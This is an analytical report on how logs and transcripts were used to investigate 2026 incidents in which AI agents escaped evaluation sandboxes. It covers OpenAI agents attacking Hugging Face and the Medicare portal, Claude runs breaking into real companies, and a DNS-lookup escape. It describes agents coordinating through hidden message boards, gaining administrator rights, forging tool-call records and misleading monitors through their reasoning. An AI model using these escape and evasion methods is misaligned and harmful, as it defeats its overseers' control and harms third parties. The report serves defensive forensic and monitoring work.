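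Hugging Face had to correct its timeline. Dubach records that the company originally gave the wrong duration and later revised it to separate the length of the whole campaign from the time inside its own systems. On 30 July it also replaced a firmer claim about benchmark answers with a statement that the datasets appeared to be connected with the benchmarks. noze's summary still describes the datasets as containing solutions. Readers who rely on such an account need to know which version it came from, and the dates on Hugging Face's corrections help with that.

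Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. After studying the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the automated scorer worked. Both explanations fit a log in which agents open files related to the benchmark, and Hugging Face could not see the agents' reasoning, which could have shown which explanation was right.

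### Evidence that turned up elsewhere

Other people later found copies of the agents' material on public websites. *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, describes a catalogue of 544 objects from two public Hugging Face repositories. A threat intelligence team retrieved 510 of them. The upload times span 8 hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of the campaign. For that period, the team could partly reconstruct the operation command by command from the agents' files.

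Swarm traces reports that in September investigators discovered that the agents had stored pieces of code in almost a million shortened web links. The investigators followed the links and reassembled more than 80,000 payloads. Hugging Face confirmed that these duplicated material from its own investigation, but it hadn't known about the list of links. The payloads included Hugging Face credentials that had been publicly available for more than two months but no longer worked, because the company had revoked them in July.

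The find supports Hugging Face's reconstruction of what the agents sent, but also shows that the company didn't know everywhere they had put it. It is least conclusive about Slack, the messaging service that Hugging Face's employees use. Swarm traces reports that the agents accessed and searched the company's messages, while DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* says it isn't clear whether the attempt succeeded. A recovered script shows what an agent intended to run, but an investigator would need the script's output or Slack's access log to find out whether it returned any messages.

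## OpenAI: the operator's records of the same intrusion

OpenAI's records contain some details missing from Hugging Face's logs. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 states that the agents did get into Hugging Face's messaging platform, although it doesn't list any messages they read. It also says that they changed a private source code repository and opened a draft pull request. The branch behind that request no longer exists, which may be why Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised branches.

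As the operator, OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and logs from its own network. It has since traced its agents' misuse of those systems back to 20 April, 80 days before the first action that Hugging Face recovered. But it did not realize until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, that they had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in May, June and early July.

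### Two routes out of the container

OpenAI gave each run its own container and controlled the container's network access from outside it. Depending on the task, an agent could use one or both of two intermediaries. Artifactory, a JFrog program, stored software packages and fetched new ones from public sites, so agents could install software without contacting those sites directly. WebCache gave some workloads access to web content under central rules. OpenAI lists poor attribution and poor visibility of a model's network actions among the risks it wanted these controls to reduce, so it presumably relied on both intermediaries to record connections.

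WebCache recorded the agents' actions fairly well. OpenAI can tell from its records that at 20:04 UTC on 26 May an agent wrote a file to a Hugging Face repository, and that 11 minutes later an agent used the same user's token to request a new private dataset. A log of only host names and byte counts couldn't have shown these actions.

Artifactory was a worse place to record connections because agents could write to it as well as download from it. They left each other notes there, first in files and later in folder names. They also found ways to make Artifactory send requests to outside sites for them. OpenAI doesn't describe the fields in its logs, but a firewall between Artifactory and the internet would normally record Artifactory as the source of such a request. An investigator would need Artifactory's own log to find the container that triggered the request, and the agents had twice gained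 administrator rights on the server holding that log before the July alert.

### One credential for many workloads

OpenAI had given many workloads the same Artifactory credential so that agents could install packages. The agents used it to post their early notes, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. OpenAI doesn't discuss how sharing the credential affected its logs, but it probably couldn't tell from the account name in an entry which workload had made the request, as with the retailer's `price-agent` account. A shared credential is also awkward to revoke, because every workload that depends on it loses access.

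On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, agents created the next message board with requests that needed no credential. A log entry for such a request would have no account name, so removing the shared credential didn't necessarily make the notes easier to trace.

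The transcripts made up for much of this. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages from the July board and looked for the agent action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Matching by time would have been harder, because the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The reviewers estimated the times of individual actions and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times.

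### Four warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. In at least two cases, its staff had noticed the behaviour and understood part of it.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and several instances of internet access that OpenAI's rules didn't allow. OpenAI doesn't name the team, identify the record in which the team noticed this, or report any decision that followed. On the same evening, agents with access to WebCache spent about an hour writing to Hugging Face with other people's tokens, setting up a relay there and requesting access to two restricted benchmark datasets. This activity came from an unrelated workload, and OpenAI has found no evidence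 connecting it to the July intrusion, but it was similar behaviour towards the same company more than six weeks earlier.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool detected a *port sweep* in the research environment, meaning that a program was contacting many machines to find out which ones accepted a connection. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop.

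The sweep was a small part of what the agents had done. The previous evening, they had gained administrator rights on Artifactory and created two administrator accounts, which should have appeared in Artifactory's list of users. OpenAI doesn't say whether the responders checked that list. The first confirmed use of those rights to run commands on the Artifactory server came on 29 June, so stopping the evaluation on 27 June might have prevented it.

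Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable, and an alert followed on 5 July. This time the responders found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories, plug-ins that could run commands, and changed settings, and they realised that someone had taken administrator control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then brought a rebuilt server online, reported the flaw to JFrog and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

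The response dealt with the compromised server but not with agents cooperating across separate runs. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board at the time. Responders had identified it eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen it about a month before that. People had read the evidence in the logs, but the information hadn't reached those who decided whether to restart the evaluations.

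Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the first runs in Wijk and colleagues' dataset had started. OpenAI reports no alert between then and 19 July, a period that includes the entire attack on Hugging Face. Evidence accumulated in Artifactory throughout that period. The part of its cache that served as the main message board eventually contained about 20 million files and folders. After an initial inspection, the reviewers estimated that less than 5% of the entries, excluding the messages, looked like ordinary package use. By that estimate, unusual entries far outnumbered normal ones, so an alarm for unusual activity would not have had to detect rare anomalies.

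The alert that exposed the intrusion came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, early on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. The monitoring tool had detected unusual identity-related API calls associated with Artifactory's *roles*, the sets of permissions its servers operated under. OpenAI doesn't list the calls, but they probably concerned accounts and permissions in its cloud systems, which a package server rarely needs to query. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37.

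In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the sensor credentials, but an investigator would want to rule that out before relying on what the sensors recorded that afternoon.

### Joining the two investigations

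At first, OpenAI had no reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face. It had read Hugging Face's notice of 16 July and contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

The connection emerged from files that agents had left in one user's account on an outside platform, which the report calls Organization 1. OpenAI's investigators found that the agents had been storing code and credentials there, and the files preserved from the account included Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own response. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the host name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

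| Found in both investigations | Could it be a coincidence? |
|---|---|
| Two Hugging Face credentials | Possibly, if they were among the credentials already exposed on the internet, since anyone could have found those |
| The account at Organization 1 | Possibly, because its login had also leaked before the agents found it |
| The host name of OpenAI's Artifactory server | Unlikely, because the server was part of OpenAI's internal research environment |

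The right-hand column is an inference from OpenAI's description of each item. The host name is the strongest link, and the three items together are unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first found the host name. If the host name was already in the evidence before 20 July, Hugging Face had a clue to the operator's identity but hadn't yet recognised its significance.

### What the logs made datable afterwards

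Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it could date many earlier events to the minute. The last column shows the number of days from each event to the alert of 19 July.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Days before the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April, 07:59 | First known file that agents wrote to Artifactory | 90 |
| 12 May, 17:06 | First note on the message board, asking for a missing file | 68 |
| 26 May, 20:04 | First confirmed file written to an outside platform | 54 |
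| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents obtain administrator rights on Artifactory | 23 |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt system | 11 |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal data to the agents | 8 |
| 11 July, 16:07 | First confirmed command on a Hugging Face server | 8 |

These are the earliest events OpenAI could confirm, so the activity may have begun earlier. The April date applies to a single Artifactory server, and OpenAI had at least one other. The timeline also seems inconsistent, because its entries for 26 May and 4 June both appear to describe the first time agents used Artifactory to reach an outside site of their choice.

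OpenAI labels its April and mid-May entries as coming from the pre-rebuild Artifactory server, so those entries probably rely on the storage that responders preserved on 5 July. The new server started with an empty cache, which removed the first message board from the live system. If responders had wiped and replaced the old server without preserving its storage, OpenAI might not have been able to date the first notes.

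After the July alert, OpenAI again saved some evidence before cleaning up. It preserved the files at Organization 1 before removing them from public view, and copied the second message board on 20 July. It also reimaged the machines it knew the agents had compromised, replacing everything on them with a clean installation, and started rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. OpenAI doesn't say whether it copied the machines' disks and memory first. If it didn't, any evidence that existed only there is lost.

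### What the outside reviewers could check

Two of the three reviewers, Wijk and Cotra, work for METR, and the third, Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research. Both organisations study risks from advanced AI. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and their report came out on the same day as OpenAI's.

OpenAI defined the period as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, which is closer to what the reviewers could examine. They saw one transcript from before the rebuild of 6 July and no message board activity between 26 June and 6 July. Wijk and colleagues explain that the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation process and its planned improvements.

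The May and 19 July warnings therefore fall outside the review's dates, and the two in between concern decisions that the reviewers had agreed not to assess. The reviewers also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and weren't asked to confirm it. The account of who saw each alert and what they decided comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so its role was less independent than the reviewers'.

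The reviewers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the reviewers state that, apart from the redactions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on Wijk and colleagues' report still found the terms too restrictive and called for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

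Within those limits, the review produced the best public evidence on how far to trust an agent's transcript. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained *spoofed* tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command while the system ran another. In one case, the command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" and no pause. All the spoofing the reviewers found was small in scale and easy to spot. They expect they missed some cases, because spoofing often involves complex background processes that the AI models they used for the search had trouble following. They also couldn't rule out more careful forgeries.

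OpenAI's report states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless the monitors read some other record or OpenAI meant only changes made to a log after it was written. A harness can save exactly the output it receives and still have a false record if the agent controls the program that produces the output. A record made outside the agent's virtual machine could expose the substitution, for instance if the hidden command opened a connection.

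The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it the day after agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster that ran Artifactory, so the agents could have edited or deleted messages before then. The reviewers consider this unlikely because they saw several attempts to change messages, none of which succeeded, but they had no transcripts from 19 July. They also had to delegate much of their reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found it unreliable at the task and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

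### Would reading the models' reasoning have helped?

OpenAI argues that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The system uses automated monitors to examine agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI hadn't applied such monitoring broadly to research workloads before the incident.

The timing is plausible. If the breach began at 04:38 on 11 July, an alert would have had to arrive by about 04:38 on 10 July. Agents had reached the internet more than three days before the breach, and the main message board had been running for more than two days. The agents were also open about what they were doing, and one reasoned that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". A monitor that read such text wouldn't have needed to infer much from network traffic.

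It is harder to tell from the claim how well the system would work next time. OpenAI states that it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitor better at finding the behaviour involved in this incident. If the deployed system includes those improvements, it succeeded on the July transcripts partly because OpenAI had already studied them. A fairer test would use a version from before the investigation, or a different incident. OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at the claim, and the outside reviewers didn't assess it.

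It doesn't give a false alarm rate either. In a hacking evaluation, agents are supposed to think about breaking into things, so harmless runs can look suspicious. If OpenAI started 30,000 harmless runs in a week and the monitor flagged one in a hundred, staff would receive 300 false alarms, about one every half hour, day and night, and might soon start to dismiss them.

An earlier alarm would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. The port-sweep alert reached OpenAI's responders two weeks before the breach, and they correctly identified the message board, but the evaluation continued.

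The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* describes another case. Two outside researchers searching the internet found 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a German wiki in May. The agents had used it as a message board too. The case doesn't test OpenAI's expanded monitoring, because it happened before the expansion and OpenAI already knew about it when the researchers found the edits. It shows that some of the evidence about an operator's agents can be on public websites, where outsiders may find it.

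### The new monitoring and the incident of 20 September

OpenAI promises a common baseline of monitoring for its identity systems, networks and cluster management systems, with additional sensors on individual machines. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch, and checks for unusually large transfers on approved connections. It aims to extend its monitoring of models' reasoning to every workload that can use tools.

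OpenAI has changed its rules for responding to alerts more than its monitoring. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity, and to page someone at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they should pause the activity, whereas on 27 June staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Paging at any hour matters because the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends.

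The published plan doesn't specify how long OpenAI will keep its logs, whether it will make them tamper-evident, or whether each run will have its own credential. These choices would determine how well OpenAI could reconstruct another incident if its staff again took months to recognize the significance.

An incident on Sunday 20 September tested part of the plan. An agent in a training run was supposed to have only an offline copy of the web, but it reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS lookups. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did flag the breach in 15 minutes, according to Forkast's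 *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

The automatic shutdown failed, which led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, five times the 30 minutes that the plan allows for deciding whether an alert is false. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

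The incident also shows why an operator needs DNS logs as well as proxy logs. The web proxy blocked the agent's first, direct attempt to contact a chatbot, so the proxy's log would normally contain a refusal. The agent sent its later questions as DNS lookups, which did not pass through the proxy. An investigator with only the proxy log could have concluded that the restriction had worked.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October in offline environments.

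## Anthropic: searching old evaluation runs for internet access

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched the transcripts of its own hacking tests to find out whether Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Unlike OpenAI, whose investigation started with an alert, Anthropic had no alert to follow up. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of them.

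The six runs make up three incidents, because Claude attacked the same company in four of them. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had built the environments. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. Anthropic says neither company knew the machines had internet access until the search.

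| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters a third party's systems |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents in the July report |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts the search and stops all its hacking evaluations |
| 24 July | It has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and contacts the three organisations |
| 30 July | It publishes its report |
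| August | It finds the January incident |
| 9 September | It publishes a longer assessment of all four |

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name, took credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. The package was available for less than an hour, but 15 outside systems ran it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

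By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face, by contrast, had detected its intruders. No one acted on any alarm from the victims' logs in these cases, so the evidence had to come from the companies running the tests.

### One run in 23,500

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so people reading a random sample of transcripts would probably find none of them. If they read a share *f* of the runs and recognise every incident they see, their chance of finding at least one of the six is about 1 − (1 − *f*)⁶.

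| Runs read | Share of the total | Chance of finding at least one of the six | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 4% | Almost none |
| 15,400 | 11% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 55,400 | 39% | 95% | 13% |
| 137,500 | 98% | Almost 100% | 95% |

The values in the last column are much lower because two of the incidents consist of a single run each. The readers would have to read nearly every run to be fairly sure of finding both.

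The transcripts are also long. The runs in question lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and in the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found the real company at action 1,816 of 2,074. A reader who stopped three-quarters of the way through would have seen only attacks on the intended target. Reading 15,400 transcripts at an hour each would take one person more than eight years of full-time work and give them an even chance of finding a single bad run.

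According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before July the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The document doesn't give the sample size. A 5% sample would have had about a one-in-four chance of including at least one of the six runs, and the automated reviewer would still have had to recognise it.

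Sampling works much better for finding the cause, because break-ins were rare but the open connection was presumably there in every run of an affected environment. An engineer who tried to open an outside website from one of those machines would have found the mistake in seconds. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated.

### The incident that the first search missed

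The July search missed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. In a different exercise from the same partner, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model then broke into a stranger's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

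Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on an "agentic search", in which AI agents look for the relevant material. The search missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. Staff noticed the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found the January incident in it. Anthropic doesn't explain how the agents missed the set. It wasn't among the 141,006 transcripts examined, so reading those more carefully wouldn't have uncovered the incident.

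Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments, and logs from agents that other agents had started. The search had two stages:

1. A scan looked for signs of internet access in the text, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total.
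2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. It fixed a fault in the July search, which had depended on someone knowing which environments had internet access.

It is harder to tell how many incidents the larger search could have missed. Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. The company gives no error rate for either stage. Even one false alarm per thousand reviewed transcripts would have given people 9,200 harmless transcripts to check.

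"No others of similar or greater severity" also does not rule out lesser incidents, and Anthropic reported some in October. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes cases found in the transcript review that began in July. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to perform example tasks on random web pages, and it submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. The department's records show that the tip was dated 18 July and flagged as spam.

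The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's duty to report an incident begins only when the company knows about it, and that few other developers could run a search this large. Much of the effort goes into reading and interpreting the transcripts. Network logs would be easier to search, because a program can compare the addresses in them with a list.

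### Would network logs have found these runs sooner?

In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed "evaluation transcripts or network logs more thoroughly". This suggests that some network logs existed, but Anthropic doesn't identify them or say who had them. Its September assessment describes only searches of transcripts. The first stage of the larger search looked for network addresses in the text of the transcripts.

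For an environment that should be offline, the network search is simple:

```
the connection succeeded
AND the destination is not one of this run's test machines
AND the destination is not the model provider's API
```

The query should return nothing. Any result means the environment isn't sealed, even if the agent did no harm, so the operator could have found the mistake on the first run in which a program contacted an outside address. It wouldn't matter that the break-ins were rare, because the query checks every connection. If the average run produced 20,000 flow records of 50 bytes each, the records for all 141,006 runs would take up about 141 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

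Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that monitoring the logs of these evaluations is difficult. The model is supposed to attack things, so existing tools flag much of its legitimate work. Incidents are also rare, and the company found them in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. This is a good argument against relying on alarms for suspicious behaviour, but it applies less to searching the logs by destination, which doesn't require judging whether an action looks like an attack.

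Irregular also says that some evaluations need controlled internet access to be realistic. For those, the query would return a lot of permitted traffic. It wouldn't have singled out the false homicide tip either, because Claude had been told to use live web pages. An investigator would have to know what Claude typed into the form.

The table below compares what the two searches could find in the four incidents. The last column is inferred from Anthropic's descriptions, because neither company's account includes network logs.

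| Incident | Evidence in the transcript | Evidence in a log at the edge of the test range |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | The model calls its target a real website | Connections to an address outside the range |
| Mythos 5 | Attempts to register accounts, the upload, and repeated claims that the internet was simulated | Connections to PyPI and email providers, but not the 15 systems' downloads |
| Research model | The scan, and the moment when the model recognised a real company | Connections to thousands of outside addresses |
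| Early Opus 4.6 | Attacks that the model describes as part of the exercise | Connections to a stranger's machine |

The network search works only if the log is in the right place and the list of test machines is exact. The research model reached the internet through its target machines, so a log at its own container could have shown only permitted connections to the target. The operator has to record traffic where it leaves the whole test range. The list has to contain individual machines because the research model attacked a neighbour of its target, and a query that allowed the entire block of cloud addresses would have missed that connection. Names are also risky. In the Opus 4.7 incident, an analyst who saw the real company's name in a log could have mistaken it for the fictional one.

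DNS queries need the same check, as OpenAI's incident of 20 September showed.

A network log could have shown that Opus 4.7 contacted a company's server, but not that the model had read user data and deleted an account. Anthropic learned about both actions from the transcript, so it knew what to tell the company.

But the model's reasoning can mislead people who read the transcript. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what the model had written. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the results of its commands one at a time, it judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly expressed that judgment in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

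Automated reviewers can make the same mistake. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning isn't always better. The monitor caught the research model's incident only because the model had written that it was causing harm. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude could see the models' reasoning when it reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts. If it could, that reasoning may have misled it in some cases too.

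The two searches also depend on different records. A transcript search needs the complete text of every run, including the output of each command, and a reliable list of which runs exist. A network search needs the connection records, the allowed destinations for each run, and a record of which machines each run used at the time. Both searches can reach back only as far as their records are kept. If the operator had kept its flow records for 90 days, a search on 23 July would have reached back only to 24 April. The flow records of the January incident would already have been deleted, because at least six months passed before Anthropic found it.

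An operator with both network logs and transcripts could query the logs first, then read the transcripts of the runs the query returns. That would be far less work than having Claude read 9.2 million transcripts. The query could also reveal connections that left no sign in a transcript, which both of Anthropic's searches would have missed.

### When a contractor holds the logs

Anthropic and Irregular shared the operator's role in these evaluations. Anthropic had the transcripts. Irregular ran the environments, so it or its cloud provider probably held any log of traffic leaving the test range. Irregular says it disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed "all relevant logs", but doesn't specify whether these included network logs or how far back they went.

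EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Irregular operated the environments in incidents disclosed by Anthropic and Meta, and in one involving OpenAI's models. Irregular could run one query over all its clients' traffic, whereas each developer could search only its own transcripts. This makes a contractor's log more valuable than any single client's records, but also harder to share, because it may contain details of several companies' unreleased models.

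The two companies' accounts don't fully agree. Irregular writes that the problem came from a single evaluation scenario and that its clients' later disclosures concern the same underlying issue. Anthropic reports a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents, and the January run involved yet another exercise. Irregular published its account in August, before Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, and may have used "scenario" more broadly. Logs showing which environments had outside connections, and when, could settle the question.

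Irregular itself recommends that companies agree in advance on a framework for sharing forensic evidence such as transcripts. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* advises customers to ask how contracts with evaluators divide responsibility and liability, and whether the logs they keep could reconstruct an incident. For a client in Anthropic's position, the contract should cover at least these points:

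- **Records.** The contractor logs connections and DNS queries at the edge of the test range, and records which machines belonged to which run.
- **Retention.** It keeps them for a fixed period and suspends deletion as soon as either side suspects an incident.
- **Copies.** The client receives a copy as the contractor makes the records. The contractor may be at fault, so it shouldn't have the only copy.
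- **Notice.** Each side has a deadline for warning the other. Anthropic identified the incidents on a Friday and notified Irregular the following Monday, while Irregular may have been running the same environments for other clients.
- **Disclosure.** Outside investigators and affected organisations can see the relevant entries without seeing other clients' data.

The contractor needs matching terms with its own cloud provider, or it may be promising records that it can't obtain.

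Anthropic's new practices for outside evaluators cover some of this. By default, a hacking evaluation's only outside connection should be to the model's API, and evaluators should continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If a run goes beyond its permitted scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. These rules would make the network query easy to write. The published version doesn't mention how long evaluators must keep their logs or whether Anthropic can obtain them.

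METR is conducting an independent investigation of the four incidents. Anthropic says the agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report concerns the company's use of AI in research and is separate from the investigation. METR (2026) also reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but did not specify which records it had scanned.

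Anthropic's description of the agreement doesn't mention Irregular's network logs. Unless Irregular has agreed to provide them, METR may have to work from the same transcripts Anthropic has already searched twice.

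## Australia's Medicare portal and a UK test: slow and fast discovery

OpenAI also searched its old runs after the attack on Hugging Face, and in August 2026 it found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website in June. The site was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up aggregate figures on Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, learned of the break-in from an email OpenAI sent on 10 September. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered misconduct by agents much faster in one of its own tests in July.

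### The break-in and the email

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on government emails and text messages, puts the break-in at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got the portal's server to carry out instructions without an account or password. According to OpenAI's email, the agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

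OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The email notifying Services Australia arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, in an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the email the following afternoon. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days from the break-in to the notice. That count uses the US date for the break-in and the Australian date for the email. The actual gap was just under 83 days.

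Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had waited to understand more of the facts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*. Marles said Altman didn't mention the incident, according to Bot Mutiny. Shortly before the email, OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

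OpenAI discovered the break-in from its own records, during a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", presumably by searching their transcripts. The review covers runs back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the review involves about 50 petabytes of data and 7,000 dedicated graphics processors, and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

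### What the portal's own logs might contain

Kwon agreed at the hearing that the break-in might have gone undiscovered without the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already said that investigators would examine why government systems failed to detect the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Neither man said what the portal had logged.

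Services Australia had some logs, and on 18 September, a week after seeing the email, its staff were still reviewing them to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. That day, a briefing for the responsible minister stated that there was no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials, in wording that closely follows OpenAI's email. Because the log review was unfinished, the briefing's assurance probably rested largely on OpenAI's search of its own records.

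The government still hasn't published what the logs contained, so outsiders can't tell whether the portal failed to record the break-in or recorded it without anyone noticing. More logging would help only in the first case. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that on 10 November the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident but withheld the full report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. The emails and text messages followed on 23 November.

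The agent probably left some trace in the server's logs. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Albanese said the site had repeatedly refused the agent, and web servers normally log refused requests along with successful ones. A typical entry contains the time, the caller's address, the method and path, the outcome and the size of the reply, but not the body of the request. The log could therefore contain the agent's instructions in full if the agent put them in the web address, but if it sent them in the body, the log would show only that a visitor had submitted something to the reporting page.

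The test file could be better evidence. A statistics portal has little reason to create a new file when a visitor requests a report, unless it saves reports to disk. An alert for unexpected files would therefore have raised few false alarms, while one for refused requests on a public website would go off constantly. If the file was still on the server in September, investigators could also have used its creation time to find the relevant part of the web log.

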